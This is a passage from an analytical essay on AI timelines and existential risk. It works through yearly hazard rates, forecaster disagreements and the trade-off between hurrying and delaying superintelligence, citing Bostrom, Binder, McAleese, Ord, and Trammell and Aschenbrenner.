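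A forecaster can avoid this confusion by dividing the probability of late arrival by cause. For example, a 20% chance of no AI before 2100 might include 8 percentage points for failed methods, 10 for bans and repeated delays, and 2 for the loss of civilisation. The 2 points for loss belong in the hazard. Removing them and rescaling the remaining 98 points to 100 leaves about an 18% chance of no AI before 2100.

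### A yearly hazard

A yearly hazard is easier to judge if one considers what else it would imply. For a given hazard, the next table gives the chance that the 81 years since 1945 would have passed without a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills at least a tenth of humanity. It assumes that one in ten such catastrophes ends civilisation for good.

| Yearly hazard of losing civilisation | Chance of loss by 2100 | Implied yearly chance of a global catastrophe | Chance of none since 1945 |
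|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 7.1% | 1% | 44% |
| 1% | 52% | 10% | 0.03% |

A hazard of 0.01% a year assumes that great disasters are rare and that people nearly always recover from them. The tournament's nuclear and biorisk experts put the chance of a global catastrophe at 0.16% a year, so about one in 16 of these catastrophes would have to be permanent to produce this hazard.

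A hazard of 0.1% is close to Ord's estimate. At the same experts' rate of catastrophe, a hazard that high would require more than half of catastrophes to be permanent, unless much of the danger comes from causes the experts were not asked about. Ord does attribute much of the danger to unforeseen causes.

At a hazard of 1% a year, civilisation would have less than an even chance of reaching 2100. That rate is very hard to reconcile with the record since 1945 if most catastrophes are survivable. Someone who believes it has to argue that the world has recently become much more dangerous, or that almost every global catastrophe would be permanent.

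The hazard may also change over time. Clancy fitted the experts' answers by assuming that the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen rises from about zero to 0.023% a year in around 2037. If AI has a median date of 2030, it will probably arrive before then, and the chance that such a pathogen ends civilisation first is about 0.02%. Spreading the experts' 1% chance by 2100 evenly over the years gives about 0.07%. With a median of 2050, the rising hazard gives 0.6% and the even one gives 0.4%. Clancy's 2037 is one of several dates that fit the answers, and only 14 biosecurity experts took part. The 2025 tests in which AI matched teams of virologists are a reason to consider an earlier date.

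### Allowing for dependence, and calculating

The easiest way to handle dependence is to describe a few possible futures, each with its own date for AI and its own hazard. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance of a long confrontation between great powers, which would delay the median date for AI to 2050 and raise the hazard to 0.3% a year. Otherwise, the median is 2030 and the hazard is 0.05% a year.

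The average hazard is 0.1%. Using it in both futures gives a 1.1% chance that civilisation is lost before AI arrives and before 2100. Using each future's own hazard gives 1.9%, and nearly nine-tenths of that comes from the confrontation. A forecaster who suspects a shared cause of this kind should calculate each future separately before averaging.

The next table assumes no such link. It combines the three yearly hazards with three median dates for AI to give the chance that civilisation is lost first. The expert panel's median is 2050, Ord's is 2038, and Kokotajlo's in July was about 2030, as was Metaculus' October median for the first general AI. These forecasts define AI differently but cover most of the published range. The first three columns of results use constant hazards with no end date. The last three assign a one-fifth chance to no AI before 2100, keep the same curve for the other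 four-fifths, and end in 2100.

| Yearly hazard | 2030 | 2038 | 2050 | 2030, one-fifth late | 2038, one-fifth late | 2050, one-fifth late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.7% | 3.3% | 1.9% | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 15% | 26% | 15% | 22% | 30% |

At a hazard of 0.1%, the late fifth adds about 1.4 percentage points to the chance that civilisation is lost first, whatever the median date. It therefore makes the largest proportional difference for people who expect AI soon. With a 2030 median, it more than triples that chance and accounts for three-quarters of the new total.

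Adding the fifth also moves the overall medians to 2032, 2043 and 2060. This adjustment is appropriate for the expert panel, whose 2050 date assumes arrival before 2100, but the result is slightly too high because the curve already includes some arrivals after 2100. Ord's 2038 already allows for very late arrival, so adding the fifth overstates his figure. The 2.5% calculated from his full range is better.

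The last step is to vary one input at a time. With the late fifth included and a hazard of 0.1%, moving the median date of AI from 2030 to 2050 doubles the answer. Moving the hazard from 0.01% to 1% multiplies it by about 76. The hazard is therefore the most important input for someone who considers that whole range plausible, but it matters no more than the date of AI for someone confident that the hazard lies between 0.05% and 0.1%.

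### Clancy's estimate of when the present era ends

Clancy also combined AI and disaster into one yearly chance. He was studying whether faster science does more good than harm, and his method relied on past trends in health and income continuing. He therefore estimated the yearly chance of leaving what he calls the current "epistemic regime", the period in which those trends remain a useful guide. That period would end if AI caused explosive economic growth, if AI killed or disempowered people, or if a nuclear war destroyed civilisation.

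Clancy started with the tournament's forecasts of extinction, of non-biological catastrophe, and of a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. These implied a yearly chance of between 0.05% and 0.7% that the present era would end. At 0.2%, roughly the geometric mean of those two figures, the era would have an even chance of lasting another 350 years. Clancy thought 0.2% was probably too low, because the era could end in other ways and the forecasts stopped at 2100.

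His second estimate added three parts:

- 1.6% a year for transformative AI, based on an Open Philanthropy panel whose members put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%
- 0.08% for extinction from causes other than AI, based on Ord
- 0.3% for a major break in economic trends, since he counted only one since about 1700

The total is about 2% a year, which gives the present era an even chance of ending within 35 years.

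The rule for an exponential race can be applied to these numbers, though Clancy did not use them to ask which event comes first. By that rule, AI would end the era 81% of the time, an economic break 15% and extinction 4%. Clancy's figure for AI now looks low. Replacing it with a constant hazard of about 5.8% a year, which matches Ord's 2038 median, raises AI's share to 94% and reduces extinction's to about 1%.

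The two estimates differ partly because they forecast different events. Economic growth above 15% is a much stricter test than the existence of AGI, because a machine could match people at most work for years before the world economy grew that fast. Anyone who treats a forecast of explosive growth as a forecast of AI's arrival will date that arrival later than the forecasters intended.

### Comparing two forecasters

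Suppose Anna puts the chance that civilisation is lost first at 0.1% and Ben puts it at 5%. Anna used a median of 2030 for AI and a hazard of 0.02% a year, the tournament experts' figure for extinction by nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens. Ben used the expert panel's median of 2050 and a hazard of 0.16% a year, the tournament experts' figure for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Their answers differ by a factor of about 46.

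Both hazards need adjusting to measure the loss of civilisation, because Anna's leaves out collapses from which the survivors never recover and Ben's includes disasters from which they would. Both accept the experts' figures, which leave 0.14% a year for catastrophes that some people survive. Anna thinks a tenth of these would cause permanent collapse, which raises her hazard to 0.034%. Ben thinks half would, which lowers his to 0.09%.

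They also have to put their AI forecasts on the same terms. Ben's date of 2050 assumed that AI would arrive before 2100, and the panel gave a 20% chance that it would not. Anna puts that chance at 5%, and says 2030 is her median if AI arrives this century. With a closing date of 2100, Anna's answer is now 0.3% and Ben's is 3.4%. Putting their estimates on the same terms has alone reduced the ratio between their answers from 46 to 11.

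They can then swap one input at a time, in both directions.

| Input swapped | Anna's value | Ben's value | Anna's answer with Ben's value | Ben's answer with Anna's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| Yearly hazard | 0.034% | 0.09% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Median date for AI | 2030 | 2050 | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Extra chance of no AI before 2100 | 5% | 20% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

Swapping the hazard changes either answer by a factor of 2.6. Swapping the median date changes Anna's answer more than Ben's, because much of Ben's risk comes from futures where AI doesn't arrive this century, whatever the median. Doing the swaps from one side only would therefore be misleading. With Anna's two timing inputs, civilisation is exposed for an average of nine years. With Ben's, it is exposed for 39, about four times as long. Their disagreement about AI therefore explains more of the gap between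 their answers than their disagreement about disasters does.

Anna and Ben's whole disagreement over the hazard is about recovery, so further debate about the chance of nuclear war would not help. On AI, they could discuss why current systems handle well-specified tasks so much better than messy ones. Wiblin considers the nature of this gap one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. They could each predict how well models will manage messy work in a year's time, and agree beforehand how far the result should move their dates.

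The size of a disagreement also depends on how one measures it. Ben's estimate of the chance that civilisation is lost first is 11 times Anna's, but only three percentage points higher. Their estimates of the chance that AI will not arrive this century differ by 15 points, which may matter more for many decisions.

### Sources that share the same evidence

Because many AI forecasts share evidence, their agreement counts for less than their number suggests. When *n* equally accurate forecasts have errors with a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as

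n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasts. With five forecasts and a correlation of 0.8, that comes to about 1.2. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI dates, but it is probably high among people who follow METR's work. It makes sense to group such forecasts by their main evidence and give each group a weight before deciding how to divide it among the members.

A forecast can be independent of others without being good. Epoch AI explains a model by Tom Davidson that, by design, uses little evidence about AI itself and gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Its errors should have little in common with those of forecasters who rely on METR, but it also leaves out nearly everything they have learned. It is more useful as a starting point for someone who distrusts recent trends than as a forecast to weigh equally against them.

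Different sources are also useful for different inputs. Forecasting platforms update quickly and can reward accuracy over a few years, so they deserve more weight on early dates for AI. They deserve less weight on extinction or the chance that AI arrives after 2100, because few participants expect to be scored on either. The expert panel is better on late arrival because it was asked directly about AGI by 2100. Specialists in weapons and disease should count for more on how a disaster would unfold, but they are not necessarily experts on whether a ruined society would recover.

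Taking the median of several forecasts can discard the late end of the distribution. If three people give chances of 2%, 2% and 40% that AI will not arrive before 2100, the median is 2% and the average is about 15%. Using the average instead of the median adds nearly ten years to civilisation's expected exposure to risk.

The choice of average also matters. Clancy's estimates of the annual chance of extinction by engineered pathogen, once the danger begins, are 0.0002% using the superforecasters' forecasts and 0.023% using the experts'. The ordinary average is about 0.012% and the geometric mean is 0.002%. If each group is equally likely to be right, the ordinary average is the correct one for calculating the chance of loss, though it depends almost entirely on the higher figure. Clancy ran his analysis with each set of forecasts, which shows when a conclusion depends on which group one believes.

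### Planning for a range of dates

Ord advises having "broad" timelines that cover both early and late dates. People with relevant knowledge, from fields as different as machine learning, psychology and economics, have disagreed for years. If two of them disagree, each should expect the other to have the better picture about half the time. Anyone who gives a narrow range of dates is in effect dismissing most of the others, which is also on Ord's list of mistakes. He adds that the best forecasters are very uncertain, as Kokotajlo's range shows.

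One objection to averaging over disagreement is that it gives too much weight to people who have not kept up with recent evidence. METR's November report is a good reason to discount older forecasts for the early dates, but it is much weaker evidence about very late arrival.

Ord also warns against treating "we don't know" as a reason to carry on as usual. He asked Wiblin to imagine a town beside a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others think it could take ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan now, because there may be no time for anything else. It should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, which will help only if the eruption comes later.

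The same reasoning applies to work that takes years. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, so a project that produces benefits only after five years loses roughly a fifth of its expected value. It may still be the best choice if it would do ten times as much good as a quicker one before that loss is counted. Emergency food supplies and treaties on nuclear weapons are slow projects that would matter most if AI came late.

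## Does the order of arrival give a reason to hurry or to wait?

A chance that civilisation is lost before AI arrives is not in itself a reason to build AI sooner. Haste helps only if it lowers the total risk. Leaving aside merger and futures in which AI never arrives, that is

total risk = P(loss first) + P(AI first) × transition risk.

Hurrying reduces the first term, because civilisation spends fewer years exposed to the background risk. It may also raise the transition risk, because people have less time to make AI safe. When Good wrote in 1966 that survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, he was in effect assuming that the reduction in background risk would outweigh any increase in transition risk.

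In the earlier case, a 12-year median wait and a background risk of 0.09% a year give a 1.5% chance that civilisation is lost first. A 5% transition risk, the danger from AI itself, brings the total to about 6.5%. Halving the median wait cuts the chance of loss first to 0.8%, but the total falls only if the transition risk stays below about 5.7%. Someone who wants AI six years sooner therefore has to show that the lost preparation time would add less than about 0.7 percentage points to the transition risk.

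### How long is it worth waiting?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits a simple rule for this trade-off to Binder (2021). Let c be the yearly background risk and p(t) the transition risk if AI arrives after t years. Civilisation survives both dangers with probability

V(t) = exp(−ct) × (1 − p(t)).

A longer wait lowers the first factor and, if safety research is succeeding, raises the second. The best moment to stop waiting is when the two effects balance. Setting the derivative of V to zero gives

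−p′(t) / (1 − p(t)) = c.

The left side is the yearly fall in transition risk divided by the chance that AI arrives safely. Waiting is worthwhile as long as this exceeds the background risk. When the transition risk is small, this roughly means that waiting another year is worthwhile if it removes more percentage points of AI risk than the background risk adds.

Suppose AI built today would carry a 10% transition risk, and each year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. If the background risk is 0.09% a year, the total risk is lowest after a wait of about 23 years, when the transition risk has fallen to 0.85%. Including the background risk during the wait, the total is then 2.9%, compared with 10% for building AI now.

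Even when the best choice is to wait a long time, waiting may reduce risk only slightly. If research removes just 1% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is still about 20 years, but it lowers the total risk only from 10% to 9.8%.

In the first example, going ahead at once would be best, instead of waiting, if the background risk were above about 1.2% a year, 13 times the figure derived from Ord. With the background risk at Ord's figure, going ahead at once would be best only if research removed less than about 0.8% of the remaining risk each year. The rule assumes that safe AI ends the background risk for good. If AI removed only half of it, there would be less reason to hurry.

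People can also apply the rule correctly and still disagree. A government that estimates a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed would stop waiting at a transition risk of 8.7%, about ten times the level that is best for humanity as a whole.

### Counting only people now alive

In his paper, Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, which he calls a person-affecting perspective. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

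His first model offers a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

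(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. Nearly all of that tolerance for risk comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%.

Bostrom then allows safety research to reduce the risk over time, as in Binder's rule. If p₀ is the risk today and r is the rate at which it falls, the best wait is

(1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

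where m₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ is the chance afterwards (1/1,400). If the logarithm is negative, the best wait is zero.

Most of the 2.5% is ordinary death from age and disease. The full 2.5% is about 28 times the yearly risk of losing civilisation derived from Ord. The table applies Bostrom's formula and Binder's rule to the same transition risks.

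| Risk if built today | Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait for people now alive (2.5% a year) | Best wait for civilisation's survival (0.09% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | None | 1.6 years |
| 10% | 10% | None | 23 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 30 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 39 years |
| 10% | 1% | None | 20 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 180 years |

Two people could agree about every danger from AI and still give opposite advice if one wants to save individuals from dying and the other wants to save civilisation. Bostrom's argument for speed would hold even if there were no risk of civilisation ending before AI arrives.

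The constant 2.5% annual death rate also makes short delays look more harmful than they are. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, by Bostrom's own figure for daily deaths. The rate for people now alive starts well below 2.5% and rises as they age. With more realistic death rates, some of the zeros in the third column would become waits of a few years.

His later models add other features of people's preferences. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the forum version of the paper, tabulates the results. If a 50% risk falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to 11.3 when people discount the future by 3% a year, because distant centuries of life then count for less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. It rises again to 8.4 if each extra year matters less to someone who already expects a long life. The changes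 are larger when research makes no progress. At a constant 50% risk, it is best to build superintelligence at once in the basic model, but best never to build it once the 3% discount is added.

### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before releasing it. He expects safety research to be most productive once researchers have the finished system to test. In his main examples, this research removes risk at a rate of 5% or 10% a year before AGI is available, 70% a year for the first 0.3 years afterwards, and 25% a year for the following year. If AGI is five years away, the risk today is 20% and the rate before AGI is 5%, the best plan in his model is to skip the five years, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years before releasing the system.

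The pause would cut the risk from 20% to about 10.5%, and taking the full five years first would cut it to about 8.1%. In his model, about 12% of people now alive would die during those five years, too many to justify the extra safety. But at a background risk of 0.09% a year, five years would add 0.45 points to the chance of losing civilisation, much less than the 2.4 points they would remove. The advice to pause at the end holds whether or not ordinary deaths are counted, but the advice to hurry towards AGI depends on counting them.

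A pause also requires someone who is able to stop once the system exists. Bostrom thinks the least harmful way to pause is for the leading developer to use up its lead over its rivals, but he notes that current leads last only a few months. At the rates he invents, a six-month pause would remove about a third of the risk, and a 1.3-year pause nearly half. A developer with a short lead could therefore get much of the benefit, but if the race left nobody with a lead, this kind of pause would not be possible.

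He doesn't recommend a fixed date. In another version of the model, developers test the system as they improve it and use the results to decide when to release it. With AGI five years away and slow early progress, testing raises the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at release from 20% to 17%. In some of his other examples, good test results shorten the pause.

Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, move the work to less careful countries or to the military, or become a permanent ban. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, making progress dangerously fast once it ended. The company pauses of 2026 came before anyone had a system that clearly qualified as AGI. On Bostrom's account, a month of delay at that stage adds less safety than a month just after AGI becomes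 available, although the companies had immediate problems to fix.

### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom first objects to Bostrom leaving out future generations, particularly since Bostrom's earlier work did so much to make people take them seriously. Haggstrom thinks this lets Bostrom disown reckless advice by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. He argues that Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to publish this analysis now and leave the one that includes future generations for later.

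Haggstrom also thinks that the model is wrong about what living people want, and that most would react with disbelief if offered a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030. Overruling them on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests would be a kind of paternalism he rejects. He adds that Bostrom never mentions consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but Haggstrom considers the consent of a solid majority a reasonable minimum.

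Commenters on the forum version made similar points. Replying to some of them, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but thought it worth studying separately because it may be part of a more plausible view. People want their children to have happy lives, which favours a longer wait, but they also want their parents to live, which favours a shorter one. On consent, he replied that patients who make the final decision about surgery may still want an analysis of the risks. He accepted that people might quote the paper loosely to support going faster.

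The reply about parents and children covers only people who already exist. It doesn't address the wish that humanity continue, which Bostrom said would need the separate analysis he had set aside. Another commenter thought the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk everything for a very slim chance of immortality. A defender answered that most people care mainly about themselves and those close to them, and cited falling birth rates. But people can have few children and still strongly prefer that humanity not die out.

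A further problem with the first model is that it averages across people. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can stand for the share of humanity that dies, rather than the chance that everyone does. If superintelligence killed 97% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years each, average life expectancy would rise from the present 40 years to 42, which the model would count as an improvement. Bostrom's later versions give less weight to very long lives, which lowers the acceptable risk, but they still add up gains and losses across different people.

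Better medicine might also achieve much of the benefit without superintelligence. In one of Bostrom's examples, AGI is five years away, the risk today is 50%, and the best pause is 1.3 years. If medicine cut deaths before release to the level he expects afterwards, the best pause would rise to 6.3 years. He doesn't estimate how likely such an advance is, so we can't tell from the paper whether waiting for it would be a better plan.

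### Counting future generations

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom took the opposite view of whose interests count. He argued that even a very long delay to technology could be the best choice if it lowered existential risk, since the future is much larger than the present. Suppose civilisation could last a billion years, all equally good. A delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that future, so it would be worth accepting to remove one percentage point of extinction risk. On this view, delay does almost no harm, and Binder's rule is the right one to use.

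McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, estimated both sides of that rule. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would reduce that chance by about one percentage point. He used Ord's estimates to put the risks that build up year by year, such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change, at 0.003% a year. On these figures, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

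Even if his one point a year is too high, the comparison still favours delay. The forecaster in the earlier table of arrival dates put the risk roughly a third to two-thirds of a point lower for each year that AGI came later. That is well above both 0.003% and the 0.09% that Ord's full list implies. But the conclusion depends on people using the time well, because stalled research would not reduce the risk.

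McAleese's 0.003% is so low because it leaves out what he calls step risks, which come from inventing a dangerous technology rather than from living with it year after year. Three of Ord's estimates, for engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers, add up to about 8% over a century, close to the 10% he gave for AI. If safe AI came first, it might protect people from these other dangers, which civilisation would have to survive without help if AI came last.

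If the other technologies carry an 8% risk and AI carries a 10% risk, facing the other technologies before AI gives a total risk of about 17%, while developing AI first gives 10%. But if waiting lowered the AI risk to 2%, the total would also be about 10%. McAleese therefore thinks speeding up AI could reduce the total risk if the other step risks are larger than AI's or growing, and that waiting is better if they are small or shrinking. Spread evenly, 8% a century is about 0.08 percentage points a year, so hurrying makes most sense if somebody is about to develop one of the other dangerous technologies.

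McAleese prefers to slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones, as Bostrom proposed in 2002. That would give AI researchers more time without exposing civilisation to new weapons. It would also require a lot of international cooperation, which a war could destroy. He also worries that chips would get cheaper during a delay, letting more groups build a superintelligence, including some with no safety staff.

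### Can faster growth make civilisation safer?

Delay looks less attractive if civilisation is already in a dangerous period that it can leave only through further progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that technology can lower risk by providing solutions sooner and by making societies rich enough to spend more on safety. They conclude that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically positive and may easily be high.

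Suppose the next stage of technological development takes 50 years at the present pace, with a background risk of 0.2% a year, or about 10% in total. Doubling the pace would cut that total to about 5%. Suppose the stage also includes dangerous experiments with a combined risk of 2%. If that risk is the same whenever people do the experiments, doing them sooner doesn't change it, so faster progress is safer overall.

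Faster progress may make the experiments themselves more dangerous, however, because there is less time to learn from each one. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say this happens when the yearly hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. If doubling the rate quadruples the yearly hazard, the experiments' total risk doubles each time the pace does:

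| Pace | Background risk | Risk from experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| Twice as fast | 5% | 4% | 9% |
| Four times as fast | 2.5% | 8% | 10.5% |

The safest pace here is a little over twice the present one. But if the background risk were McAleese's 0.003% a year, the safest pace would be only about a quarter of the present one. The safest pace is still above zero, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner say, but it could be much slower than now. Their result is an objection to stopping technology altogether. To show that AI in particular should come sooner, one would also need estimates of the background risk and of how much rushing adds to the danger.

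Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the argument was that people gain less from extra consumption as they get richer, so they should be willing to give up more of it to stay alive. Risk would rise at first and then fall, and faster growth would shorten the dangerous period. Carl Shulman objected, in remarks quoted in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, that the argument treats safety policy as a single decision by the whole world about how much danger to accept. Rival governments and companies don't decide that way, and each may leave safety to the others.

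*Summary*, a forum post about the philosopher David Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward*, reports another objection, which is that Aschenbrenner's model ties risk to how much people consume, while the most worrying dangers plausibly come from new technology. If so, spending more of a society's wealth on safety might not reduce the risk. Both objections weaken the argument from wealth, but they do less to weaken the simpler point that a society that advances faster spends fewer years exposed to each existing danger.

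A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* thinks the case for speed also fails if the peak of the danger is high enough, and gives AGI as the likely example. There is less reason to hurry when the danger has only begun to rise than when it is already near its peak. The commenter would rather lower the peak by spending a larger share of resources on safety while growth continues. This is compatible with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result, because faster progress on vaccines or food supplies could shorten other dangers without making AI arrive sooner.

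### Should emulation or enhanced humans come first?

An emulation of a particular person would start with that person's values and memories, whereas the makers of an AI have to give it suitable aims. Emulated researchers could also work on AI safety at high speed. For these reasons, someone might want to delay advanced AI until emulation exists.

But whoever owned an emulation could copy, alter and run it, and its character might drift over time. Human values also don't guarantee kindness, as Vinge noted. Research into emulation might even produce brain-like AI first, which could be harder to understand than other kinds, though this risk seems small at present.

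Emulation would probably lead to advanced AI anyway, so civilisation would face two transitions instead of one. Suppose AI carries a 10% transition risk if it comes first and 5% if emulations help to prepare for it. Emulation first would then be safer only if its own transition risk were below about 5%. Delaying AI from 2038 until 2064, Sandberg's median date for emulation, would also add about 2.3 percentage points of background risk at 0.09% a year, so emulation's own risk would have to be below about 3%. Preferring emulation first also assumes that governments could hold AI back for those 26 years.

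Biologically enhanced people fall outside the definition of merger but raise a similar question. Bostrom says that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, seem to favour eventually building superintelligence with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. McAleese points out that such people would speed up AI as well as safety research. He thinks they might help safety research more, because engineers can build AI by trial and error, while making it safe may take foresight and mathematical ability. More intelligent people might also take the danger more seriously.

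His main doubt is about timing. Children conceived early in 2027 with enhanced intelligence would not turn 20 until late 2047, after many of the forecast dates for advanced AI. If the risk of losing civilisation is 0.09% a year, waiting 20 years for them would add about 1.8 percentage points to that risk, which a modest improvement in AI safety could offset. In Bostrom's model, 39% of people now alive would die during the same 20 years.
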